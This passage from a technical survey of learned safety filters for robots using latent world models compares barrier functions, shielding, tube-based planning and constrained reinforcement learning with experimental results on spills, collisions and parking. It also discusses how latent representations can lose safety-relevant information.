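| 0.2 | 37.9% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| 1 | 19.7% | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

At $c = 0$, the value is not allowed to fall, and the planner often stalls. At $c = 1$, the planner nearly always reaches the target but often hits the obstacle. The best of 35 settings of a collision classifier succeeded in 63.6% of plans, 12 percentage points below the best barrier. Even with the strictest barrier setting, 11.8% of plans collided. A valid barrier with exact corrections would have prevented collisions in all plans that started safely.

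The barrier's advantage did not carry over to obstacles of random size and position, where its success rate fell to 33.0%, compared with 70.5% for the original classifier-based planner under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles, which left the barrier poorly prepared for the states that the corrected planner visits. Many of those states already had negative values, where the barrier condition helps little. With $c = 0.05$, for example, a step from −0.28 to −0.266 satisfies the condition, although the arm may still be inside the obstacle.

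### Barriers with other assumptions

Three other latent barriers differ mainly in what people must supply. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires a detector that reports every safety violation during training. Its method trains a barrier-like function together with the policy, so it produces a safer policy rather than a filter for other policies. The loss combines the usual reward with penalties when $B$ has the wrong sign or falls too fast. In all six tasks of a standard simulated benchmark, the trained agent committed fewer violations than two earlier methods that also learned world models from images. But the agent learned by exploring, so it had to commit violations during training. The barrier condition also applies only to the average predicted next state, which can be safe even when the possible outcomes are not.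 For example, if an egg may land just off either side of a plate, its average landing point is in the middle of the plate.

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a barrier function without examples of failure. People supply safe demonstrations, and the barrier keeps the robot in situations that resemble them. To obtain negative examples, the method picks actions a demonstrator would be unlikely to take, predicts the latent states they would lead to one step ahead, and treats those states as unsafe during training. In a simulated room, the filter cut the share of time a robot spent in collision or out of bounds from 46.7% to 0.3%. In a simulated corridor, it cut a car's time in collision from 81.0% to 1.6%.

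This approach suits hazards that are too harmful to demonstrate, but the filter also resists unfamiliar states that are harmless. The demonstrations must contain no state from which failure is already unavoidable, even if the failure itself never appears in them. The method also assumes that the rate of change of the latent state depends linearly on the action, which is more accurate for steering than for a gripper closing on a soft bag. This assumption lets the filter compute the closest permitted action exactly, and the whole filter runs in under 5 milliseconds.

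Anand and Kolathaya (2025), in *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, trained a barrier and a controller together on a world model with frozen DINOv2 features. They reverse the barrier's sign, so negative values are safe. Their method needs labelled examples from a safe region and an unsafe one, chosen so that a robot starting in the safe region can stay out of the unsafe one. In their pendulum task, the pendulum was nearly upright and slow in the safe examples, and tilted more than 90° or swinging fast in the unsafe ones. An engineer can guess these regions for a pendulum, but choosing them for a bag of sweets would require knowing part of the unsafe set in advance. LatentCBF needs labels only for spills that have already happened, and computes the rest of the unsafe set. Anand and Kolathaya tested their method on the pendulum and a simulated car, and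 state that it gives no formal guarantee.

### Switching or correcting

Correction works best when a slightly different action still does the job, such as a slower lift or a better grasp. When the only safe response is to stop or back away, switching to a fallback policy works just as well and has fewer parts. Switching also requires less of the critic, which must be accurate about the safety threshold but doesn't have to rank similar actions. Not knowing which task policy the robot will run is another reason to prefer switching.

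Correction can also stall a robot. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that barrier filters can create new resting points and endless loops. For example, when a robot drives straight at an obstacle and its goal is directly behind the obstacle, the smallest correction is to slow the robot down. The filter keeps slowing it until it stops in front of the obstacle, so it never goes around.

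Some filters compromise between the two designs. The F-16 filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) blends the pilot's command with a backup controller's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears the boundary. Blending avoids sudden jumps, but a mixture of two safe actions may be unsafe. For example, averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can lead straight into it. LatentCBF also mixes actions, but it scores each mixture before using it.

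A network can also learn the correction directly. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) added a learned correction to a fixed policy for a robot hand that turns objects between its fingers. With motion capture tracking the object, the correction reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. They trained the filter in a conventional simulator, where the distance between object and hand defines a drop, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would work with a learned margin.

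### What a barrier trained on samples proves

A barrier proves safety only if its condition holds at every state in the safe region, but training lowers a loss only at sampled states. As Castañeda and colleagues note, a finite number of points leaves almost all of the region unchecked.

Smoothness can extend a check from one point to the points around it. If the condition holds at a sample with 0.1 to spare and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it also holds everywhere within 0.1 of that sample. A few hundred samples can cover a square with sides of length 1, but covering the corresponding cube in 512 dimensions takes more than $10^{512}$. Real observations fill only a small part of that space, but nobody can describe that part well enough to check all of it. *From Points to Sets* (2026) proposes evaluating a barrier over a whole set of possible latent states and using the worst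 value, which accounts for uncertainty about the current state better than evaluating a single point.

Verifying a barrier at every latent state would give a result that applies only to the learned dynamics, and extending it to the physical robot requires further conditions. Without such a proof, builders can still measure how well a barrier works. Mootz and colleagues point out that a barrier value can serve as the danger score in conformal calibration, so the bound on missed hazards can hold even if the barrier does not satisfy the barrier condition.

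## Building the constraint into planning or training

The filters described so far check actions that a separate task policy has chosen, and most need a value function that takes a long time to train. Some methods skip the value function and check the policy's next few actions directly in the world model. Others restrict a planner to plans that satisfy the constraint, or train the task policy itself to avoid the hazard.

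### Checking the next few actions

Many task policies propose several actions at once. In model-predictive shielding, the world model predicts the states those actions would lead to, and the margin function scores each one. Kim and colleagues convert the scores into failure probabilities and let the robot proceed only if the highest one stays below a threshold:

$$\max_{1\le k\le H}\ p_{\text{fail}}(\hat z_{t+k}) < \epsilon .$$

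If the proposed plan fails the safety check, the robot carries out a fallback plan that an engineer designed in advance. In one pouring experiment, the task policy proposed 16 actions, the world model simulated all of them, and the arm carried out the first eight before the next check.

This removes the need to train a value function and a safety policy, and it avoids the errors that come from discounting. A new hazard needs only a new margin function. But the check covers nothing beyond the last predicted state. In the toy example with the bag of sweets, a shield that predicts two steps ahead from the resting bag finds a fast lift and then a tipping bag, both with positive margins, so it lets the arm start. It predicts the spill one step later, when nothing can prevent it. Predicting three steps ahead would have been enough to avoid the spill. In general, the horizon must be at least as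 long as the delay between the last chance to avoid the hazard and the hazard itself, but predictions get less reliable as the horizon grows.

Predictions can also fail within the horizon. Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a task policy trained to spill. When the world model used only a colour camera, it predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. When it also used a touch sensor, it did so for only one such sequence.

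*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) adds latent shielding, an early form of this method, to a Dreamer agent. Before each action, the shield simulated 10 or 20 trajectories that began with the proposed action and continued with the agent's own policy. If too many of them entered an unsafe state, the shield tried other actions, and if none seemed safe, it picked one at random. In a grid world with random layouts, violations fell from 33.7 to 4.5 per test episode. During training they fell only from 15,309 to 14,018, because the agent had to commit violations to learn to recognize them. The researchers also had to phase in the shield, because with an untrained model it may reject harmless actions and keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct the model.

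The horizon was two steps in the grid world and six in a driving task, so the shield missed hazards that took longer to develop. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added learned critics that estimate what happens after the end of each trajectory. Latent safety filters rely entirely on the critic and need to predict at most one step ahead while the robot is running.

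### Testing the fallback

A shield doesn't need a critic if it tests a backup policy rather than the task policy's later actions. The method in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) simulates one proposed action, followed by the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the action only if the backup policy can still bring the system to safety. If the shield rejects the next action, the robot follows the backup policy it has already tested. The horizon only has to be long enough for the backup policy to reach safety, such as the time a car needs to stop.

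This makes the shield more cautious than a filter with an accurate value function. If a car can steer around an obstacle but can't brake in time, an accurate value function rates its state as safe, but a shield with braking as its only fallback would never let the car enter that state. Shielding is the better choice when a robot has an obvious fallback, such as stopping, and hazards develop within a few seconds. An arm holding a tipping bag has no obvious fallback, so training a safety policy is worth the effort.

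### Parking a trailer

A planner generates many action sequences, predicts the result of each, and carries out the beginning of the best one. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) built the fallback test into this kind of search. The planner had to use overhead images to park a simulated car or tractor-trailer without colliding, leaving the workspace or letting the trailer jackknife (fold against the tractor).

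Two extra networks translate the latent states into physical quantities. One predicts the vehicle's future positions and headings, and the other marks the obstacles in the current image. The team measured the largest scaled prediction error in each of 1,000 held-out drives and used conformal calibration to find an error band that covers a whole drive with 95% probability. The shield then checks every position within that band, with braking to a standstill as the fallback. It tests each candidate plan and also the weighted average that the planner proposes, because an average of safe plans may be unsafe.

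The table shows the share of 96 attempts that ended with the vehicle parked and no violation.

| Planner | Car | Tractor-trailer | Car, photorealistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for low predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Predicted positions, no shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield, no allowance for error | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Full method | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

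The full method had no violations in 288 attempts. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer attempts were unsafe. The shield probably raised the success rate because an attempt that ends in a collision can't succeed. However, the method needs recordings that include the vehicle's true position and constraints that engineers can write as distances and angles, so it suits parking much better than preventing spills.

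### Planning with room for model error

LS3, the early latent planner of Wilcox and colleagues, required each plan to avoid the hazard and end in the learned safe set with high probability. Requiring plans to end in the safe set raised the success rate during training from 37% to 65% in a simulated task of pushing three blocks, and cut the rate of violations from 25% to 10% with a two-jointed arm. With LS3, a surgical robot also learned to guide a real cable past an obstacle, with fewer violations than two comparison methods that failed to learn the task.

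LS3 accounted for prediction error only through the uncertainty in its learned dynamics model. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues use measured error instead. Their planner, SLS², also computes a feedback policy, a rule for correcting the robot's course when it deviates from the plan.

Engineers call the range of states that the robot may reach around its plan a tube, and feedback keeps this tube narrow. For example, the latent state might be a single number, with each prediction off by up to 0.1. If the robot carries out the planned actions regardless, the errors can add up to 1.0 after ten steps. If it corrects half of its deviation at every step, the largest possible deviation is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it never reaches 0.2.

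The actual latent states in the constrained tasks consist of 10 or 24 numbers. Half of them encode the image, and the other half encode how it changed since the previous image.

1. The researchers compare predictions with recorded transitions. They describe the errors $e$ by an ellipsoid, $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e \le q$, in which $\Sigma$ gives the shape and $q$ the size. For a plan of $T$ steps and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, conformal calibration picks the $q$ that covers a single error with probability $1-\delta/T$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $T = 10$, this is 99%.
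2. The planner approximates the latent dynamics near the plan by linear equations. A matrix $\Phi_{k,j}$ gives the part of the error from step $j$ that remains at step $k$ after the corrections. The tube at step $k$ consists of the planned state plus every combination of the remaining errors.
3. The planner tightens the constraint so that the whole tube satisfies it, and not just the planned state $\hat z_k$:

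$$\ell(\hat z_k) \ \ge\ \eta + \tau_k, \qquad \tau_k = \sum_{j<k} \left\| \nabla \ell(\hat z_k)\, \Phi_{k,j} \right\| .$$

Here $\eta$ allows for errors in the margin function, and $\tau_k$ is a linear approximation of the most the margin can drop within the tube. In the one-number example, suppose the margin changes by 1 per unit of distance and $\eta = 0.1$. After ten steps, the required margin is 1.1 without feedback and about 0.3 with it.

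4. The tube must also stay inside a region that contains about 90% of the recorded latent states, which keeps the plan in familiar territory.

The planner chooses the actions and the corrections together, carries out the first action, and plans again from the next image.

Nath and colleagues prove that the latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each step's error falls outside its ellipsoid with probability at most $\delta/T$, so the chance of this happening at any of the $T$ steps is at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the recorded ones, that the ellipsoids computed along the plan cover the errors at the states the robot actually reaches, and that the linear approximation holds. The bound applies to one plan of five or ten steps, not to a whole task.

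In the experiments, this guarantee was weaker than the theorem might suggest. For the rope task, the researchers tolerated a miss rate of 40%, so the proof gives at best a 60% probability. The calibration data also came from the expert recordings used to train the models. A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so the tubes may be too narrow.

### Simulated results and a real rope

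Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks with about 35 random starts and goals each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid folding back on itself, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. Each cell gives the share of runs that were safe, then the share that were safe and reached the goal.

| Method | Two-jointed arm | Cube | Rope |
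|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Same constraints, no tube | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| No constraint | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The tube made a large difference for the cube and the rope. The comparison with the latent safety filter is weaker evidence, because Nath and colleagues trained that filter themselves and normally used a threshold of zero, which leaves no margin for error. The filter did worse on the rope than no filter at all, so its value function was probably poorly trained.

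SLS² also took 0.65 seconds to plan each step of the rope task, while the recordings had a step every 0.05 seconds. Planning at that speed is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

In a hardware test, two KUKA arms stretched a real rope and moved it forward to match goal images, using only a colour camera. The planner ran without obstacles, tubes or safety constraints, so the test showed that planning with the world model can work on a real rope but didn't evaluate the safety method.

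This kind of planning is a good choice when a goal image can specify the task, the robot can pause between steps, and there is enough data to measure the model's errors. A separate filter is more convenient for a robot that already has a good task policy.

### Correcting the search with a barrier

Ravula and Ramesh's motion planner corrects each step instead of computing a tube. It starts from the arm's current latent state and repeatedly adjusts that state to reduce an objective that combines the distance to the target with a penalty for unusual latent states. Each step of this search becomes a point on the arm's path.

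An earlier version of the planner added a collision classifier to the objective, but its abrupt scores often left the search stuck near obstacles. Ravula and Ramesh replaced it with their barrier. If a step lands at $z$ with a barrier value below the required $B_{\text{min}}$, the planner moves it to

$$z + \kappa\,\nabla B(z), \qquad \kappa = \frac{B_{\text{min}} - B(z)}{\|\nabla B(z)\|^2} .$$

For example, if the required value is 0.4, the actual value is 0.1 and the slope is 2, then $\kappa$ is 0.3/4 = 0.075. The state moves by 0.075 × 2 = 0.15, which raises the barrier value by about 0.3. The planner caps $\kappa$ at 1. It also clears the optimiser's momentum after each correction, because the momentum would push the next step back towards the obstacle.

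The method did best with a barrier trained on four obstacle positions, where 83.8% of plans reached the target without a collision, compared with 75.6% for the single fixed obstacle. Ravula and Ramesh suspect that training on several positions made the barrier smoother. Planning with the fixed obstacle took about 95 milliseconds per query, much less than a full run of SLS². However, the planner's steps are optimiser steps, so the results don't show how well the planner would handle moving objects.

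### Training a policy under a cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the constraint into the task policy. The agent receives a reward for progress and a cost for each violation, and it learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit $b$. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, applied this to a Dreamer agent whose world model predicts costs as well as rewards. With $J^R$ for the expected reward and $J^C$ for the expected cost, the problem becomes

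$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J^R(\pi) - \lambda\bigl(J^C(\pi) - b\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost is penalized. Training raises $\lambda$ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

In one version of SafeDreamer, the policy learns in imagined rollouts of 15 steps and then acts without any search. In another, the agent plans before every action. It discards action sequences whose predicted cost is too high and keeps the remaining ones with the highest predicted reward. If too few remain, it looks for the sequences with the lowest predicted cost instead. The planning version earned more reward among moving obstacles, while the trained policy did better on a task that required pushing a box in a particular way.

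On five simulated navigation tasks with camera input, the trained policy earned similar rewards to LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, but its penalties for safety violations were 94.3% lower and close to zero. But the agent learned by acting in the simulator, so it committed some violations during training. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) avoids this for simulated driving by training entirely on recorded data.

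Training the constraint into the policy makes sense when the hazard is fixed and the robot has to work close to it every day. The policy can learn a better grasp, whereas a filter can only stop or adjust a bad one. But a new hazard requires more training, and nothing checks the trained policy's actions unless the builder adds a filter.

### What an average cost permits

A limit on expected cost doesn't rule out rare disasters. Suppose each lost sweet adds 1 to the cost, a full bag holds 100 sweets, and the limit is an average cost of 1 per episode. A robot that loses the whole bag in one episode out of 100, and no sweets in the others, stays within the limit.

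| Policy | Cost in 99 episodes out of 100 | Cost in the remaining episode | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Both policies meet the limit. If the fast one earns more reward, training will favour it, even though it empties the bag once in 100 episodes. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would still allow an empty bag once in 1,000 episodes. A designer could set the penalty for an emptied bag at 10,000, but would then need to choose a suitable penalty for every kind of accident.

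Testing may not reveal the problem either. Huang and colleagues evaluated their agents over ten episodes in each of five training runs, for a total of 50. A disaster that happens in 1% of episodes has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of them.

A latent safety filter has a similar weakness if it averages the safety value over several predicted outcomes.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

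Planners and training algorithms both search for options that score well. The more options they compare, the more likely they are to find one that scores well only because of an error in the world model or the margin function.

A small error rate adds up over many candidate plans, as it does over repeated proposals from a task policy. If the margin function wrongly accepts 2% of unsafe plans and a planner considers 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%, provided the errors are independent. Unsafe plans are often quicker, since going straight through an obstacle is shorter than going around it, and the planner would then prefer the wrongly accepted plan to all the safe ones. Errors in the predicted motion have the same effect. Even if they average out to zero, the predictions for the chosen plan will tend to be too optimistic.

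Conformal calibration doesn't remove this problem. The parking planner examines 1,344 candidates per planning cycle for the car and 3,840 for the tractor-trailer, but Kim, Yuceel and colleagues note that their 95% coverage applies to a single trajectory, not to all the candidates at once. They also measured coverage on actions from recorded drives rather than on plans chosen by a search. The planner that only penalised low predicted clearance had violations in 36.5% of car attempts, 41.7% of tractor-trailer attempts and 12.5% of attempts in the photorealistic scene. Selection of over-optimistic predictions may explain some of these violations, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from ordinary prediction error.

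Restricting plans to familiar latent states is a partial remedy, because an unfamiliar action in a familiar state can still produce a large error. When Nath and colleagues applied this restriction without the tube, the share of safe runs rose from 25% to 31% for the cube but fell from 78% to 69% for the rope.

Policy training involves an even longer search, with many updates against the same model predictions. SafeDreamer partly corrects for this by collecting new experience as it trains. If the policy exploits a model error, the error will show up when the policy runs in the simulator, and the world model can learn from the result. On a real robot, finding the error this way might break an object. An agent that trains only on recordings can't collect the new experience needed for this correction.

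A separate filter is less exposed to this problem, because the task policy usually doesn't choose actions by their safety score. But the safety policy is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so it can also exploit the critic's errors. LatentCBF searches among thousands of candidate actions, and the one it picks may pass the safety check only because of an error.

Builders can reduce the risk by checking the final plan with a method the search did not use, such as Ravula and Ramesh's exact collision check. No exact simulator exists for a torn bag, so a second learned model could check the plan, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if both learned from the same recordings. Ravula and Ramesh also suggest retraining the barrier on steps taken by the corrected planner, so that the training data include the situations its search leads to.

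## Checking whether the latent state keeps what safety depends on

A latent safety filter decides from the latent state alone, so two physical situations with the same latent state get the same decision. Suppose a robot arm is about to tip an opaque bottle over a table. If the bottle is full of rice, the rice will spill; if it is empty, nothing will happen. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the filter has to either allow both motions and accept the spill, or refuse both and block a harmless one. Better training of the margin function or the value function can't solve this, because both receive only the latent state. Calibration can't solve it either, because a filter meets a strict limit on missed hazards by refusing to let the arm tip either bottle.

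The sensor may fail to capture the difference between two situations, as with the bottle, or the encoder may drop a difference that the image shows. A better encoder helps only in the second case. A latent state that serves the task well may still be inadequate for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can lead to the same expected reward but differ in the one fact that determines which action is safe.

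### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways missing information harms a filter. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell from its observations whether the hazard has already occurred. In a prediction gap, the robot can observe the hazard once it has occurred but can't reliably predict it from earlier observations. Their experiments with hot wax and with rice each isolate one of these gaps.

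Classical control also involves quantities that no sensor measures, but an engineer who lists temperature among the state variables knows that it isn't measured and can estimate it from how long a pan has been on the hotplate. A world model learns its own state from recordings. If the recordings don't show the temperature, the latent state may contain nothing that corresponds to it, and the builder will get no error message.

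### Wax on a hotplate

In the wax experiment, the task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 180 recordings in which a person moved the pan vertically, and tested each of three filters in 20 trials. The temperatures in the table are based on the assumption that brightness in the infrared image rises evenly from 57 °C to 77 °C, which fits the paper's conversion of the failure limit.

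| World model | Pan lifted | Temperature at takeover (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 3 of 20 | 69 ± 6 °C |
| Colour and infrared cameras | 20 of 20 | 71 ± 1.5 °C |
| Colour camera, trained to reconstruct infrared | 20 of 20 | 67 ± 4 °C |

The filter with only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. On average it took over before the wax was too hot, but its safety policy then usually left the pan where it was. The policy may have done this because the world model predicted that lifting the pan would be as dangerous as leaving it. In one held-out recording of a safe lift, the model predicted that lifting would lead to overheating. Across all the test predictions, it wrongly predicted danger in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared.

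In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up while it stands on a hot area but looks burnt in the colour image only after it leaves. The safety policy trained on colour images stopped on the hot area and stayed there, because in its imagined rollouts only driving away led to an image of a burnt vehicle. When it was also trained on infrared images, the policy drove off before the vehicle overheated.

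The third filter in the table shows that the robot may need the extra sensor only during training. Its encoder received colour images alone, but the decoder had to reconstruct the infrared image too, so the model learned how temperature responds to the robot's actions. This restored the lifting, but the filter took over earlier than the one with the infrared camera, and at much more variable temperatures, because a colour image still doesn't show how hot the wax is.

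Lifting was the right response at any temperature, so the safety policy could learn it without knowing the temperature. The same remedy would probably help less when the right response depends on the hidden quantity, such as with a bottle that needs a firm grip when full and a light one when empty.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice experiment, the colour camera showed every spill but not whether the bottle was full. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training recordings. Kim and colleagues compensated by calibrating each filter's threshold, as described earlier, and both filters then let through 14% of the pours from a full bottle. The filters differed in another 50 trials each with an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless.

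| Sensors | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch sensor | 14% | 60% |

The camera-only filter allowed almost the same share of pours in both conditions, so it did about as well as a filter that allowed one pour in six at random. Calibration made it safer only by making it refuse nearly every pour. The touch sensor on the robot's finger let the filter distinguish many empty bottles from full ones, but the filter still refused 40% of the harmless pours.

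### A test for missing information

Kim and colleagues also looked for a way to detect an estimation gap before building the filter. Their test estimates the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$, which is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. They divide it by the initial uncertainty, the entropy $H(Y)$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)} .$$

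The score is 0 if the observation carries no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. The estimate uses a linear classifier, called a probe, trained to predict the label from the encoder's output on new recordings. The probe's average logarithmic loss on further recordings replaces $H(Y\mid X)$. This loss can't be smaller than $H(Y\mid X)$ on average, so the estimate is a lower bound on the score.

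Suppose 20% of the frames show a failure, which makes the entropy 0.72 bits. If the probe's average loss is 0.56 bits, the score is (0.72 − 0.56)/0.72, or about 0.22. A probe that always answers "safe" would be right 80% of the time but score zero, which is why the score separates the sensors more clearly than accuracy does.

| Observation | Wax: score | Wax: accuracy | Rice: score | Rice: accuracy |
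|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared or touch sensor | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

For the wax, the score correctly shows that the colour camera is the weak sensor. But for the rice, the colour camera scores almost perfectly even though it can't support a good filter. The test only checks whether a spill has occurred, so it can't detect a prediction gap.

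A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a linear probe may miss something that a larger network could use. The probe also uses single observations, so it misses anything the latent state accumulates over time, such as how long the pan has been on the hotplate. Nor does the score predict whether the safety policy will work. The encoder trained to reconstruct infrared scored only 0.15, but its filter lifted the pan every time. The wax scores also come from only four recordings, because Kim and colleagues used 32 of the 40 to train the probe and another four to calibrate it.

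To measure prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues gave the world model three steps of a held-out recording, had it predict the next 16, and compared the predicted safety labels with the true ones. The two rice models had nearly the same overall $F_1$ scores, 0.988 and 0.991, presumably because most of the predictions were easy. The difference became clear only in the cases where their predictions differed, and the model with touch was right in 75% of those. A builder with only one model can't make this comparison, but can separately check the predictions made just before recorded failures.

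### Overlap

A builder may also want to know how many safe actions a given latent state will force the filter to refuse. Mootz and colleagues measure this with labelled recordings. Each recorded transition (a state and the action taken there) is labelled a hazard if the fallback can't recover from it, and safe otherwise. Two recorded transitions almost never have the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

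Suppose 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards fall into four cells.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 15 + 5)/100, or 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all three to stop every recorded hazard, so it also refuses half of the safe transitions. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter of this type can do better. If another encoder placed the single hazard from cell B in cell D, the overlap would fall to 0.2.

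One hazard or one wrong label can thus change the result considerably. Cell size can too, because very small cells would each hold a single transition, making the overlap zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells, but it means little in isolation. A trained classifier can also distinguish transitions within a cell, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

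### Three places for the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare the three designs mentioned earlier. One uses the safety labels to train a classifier on a finished world model, another uses them to train the world model itself, and the third uses them to train a separate encoder for the filter.

The test used a simulated maze in which a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. In each episode, a block stood in one of seven places. The encoders received two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed the block. Each action was five pushes, and the fallback was to brake. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions and set each filter's threshold for a miss rate of 2%.

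They also built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block stood in a different place, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs separated | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
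| Classifier on the finished world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 0% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate encoder for safety | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 86% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block, compared with 7% for the filter with the separate encoder. The other two filters had even fewer collisions, mainly because they stopped the ball so often that it made no progress.

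The block was visible in the images, but the ordinary world model's latent state was nearly the same wherever the block stood. Its filter refused both actions in 484 scene pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The filter still met the 2% limit on missed hazards, because most hazards involved walls, which don't move. But it missed 15% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 3% for the separate encoder.

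Missing information only partly explains the refusals. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same classifier on the complete true state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. An encoder trained on the labels apparently also arranges the information so that a small classifier can use it.

These results come from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained each of the two world-model encoders only once and report only one weight for the label loss, so a larger weight might have preserved the block. In the runs with the planner, the filter with the separate encoder also used a different classifier, trained together with that encoder, so the comparison of goals reached doesn't fully isolate the encoder's effect.

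The separate encoder also lacks latent dynamics, so it can't produce the imagined rollouts from which a safety policy learns. It suits a robot that already has a fallback, such as braking. In the bag-of-sweets example, a builder would have to train new latent dynamics for the encoder or find another way to compute the unsafe set.

### Why prediction training loses the block

An encoder trained together with the latent dynamics can make prediction easier by discarding information. In the extreme case, it maps every image to the same vector, which makes prediction trivial. Developers prevent this collapse by requiring the latent states to be spread out, but that requirement doesn't determine which information the states must keep.

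Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that this kind of training can reach its lowest possible loss while the encoder discards every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which a small deviation grows by itself. Their smallest example has two variables. In suitable coordinates, a deviation $u$ grows by a quarter at each step, while another quantity $s$ shrinks:

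$$u_{t+1} = 1.25\,u_t + a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.85\,s_t + 0.6\,a_t .$$

Suppose the latent state can hold only one number and the encoder keeps only $s$. The model can then predict the next latent state perfectly from the current one and the action, so the prediction loss is zero. Rescaling $s$ satisfies the requirement that the latent states be spread out. An uncorrected deviation of 0.01 in $u$, however, exceeds 1 after 21 steps without affecting the latent state. Keeping only $u$ would also give zero loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor keeping $u$, the variable that matters.

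Safe recordings can make the dangerous variable look unimportant, because a policy that avoids failure rarely produces large deviations in the dangerous direction. Toso and colleagues reflect this in the example by making the starting values of $s$ vary 30 times as much as those of $u$.

Their remedy is to make another network reconstruct the robot's actions from the latent states at the start and end of a short sequence. The encoder then has to keep whatever the actions change. For linear systems, they prove that perfect reconstruction preserves every direction the actions can reach within the sequence. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, a simple feedback controller designed from the latent dynamics failed in all ten trials with ordinary training and succeeded in all ten with action reconstruction. Planners that searched over action sequences did well with both kinds of training,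 so ordinary training had not removed all the relevant information.

This remedy is not enough for a safety filter, because many hazards involve things the robot doesn't move. The world model that lost the block in the maze had been trained with this same action reconstruction. The ball's motion was enough to identify the pushes, so the encoder didn't need to represent the block. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) goes further by splitting the latent state into a part that the actions influence and a part that they don't, then planning only with the first part. This makes planning more robust to moving objects in the background. But the robot doesn't control a person walking past either, so a safety filter would need both parts.

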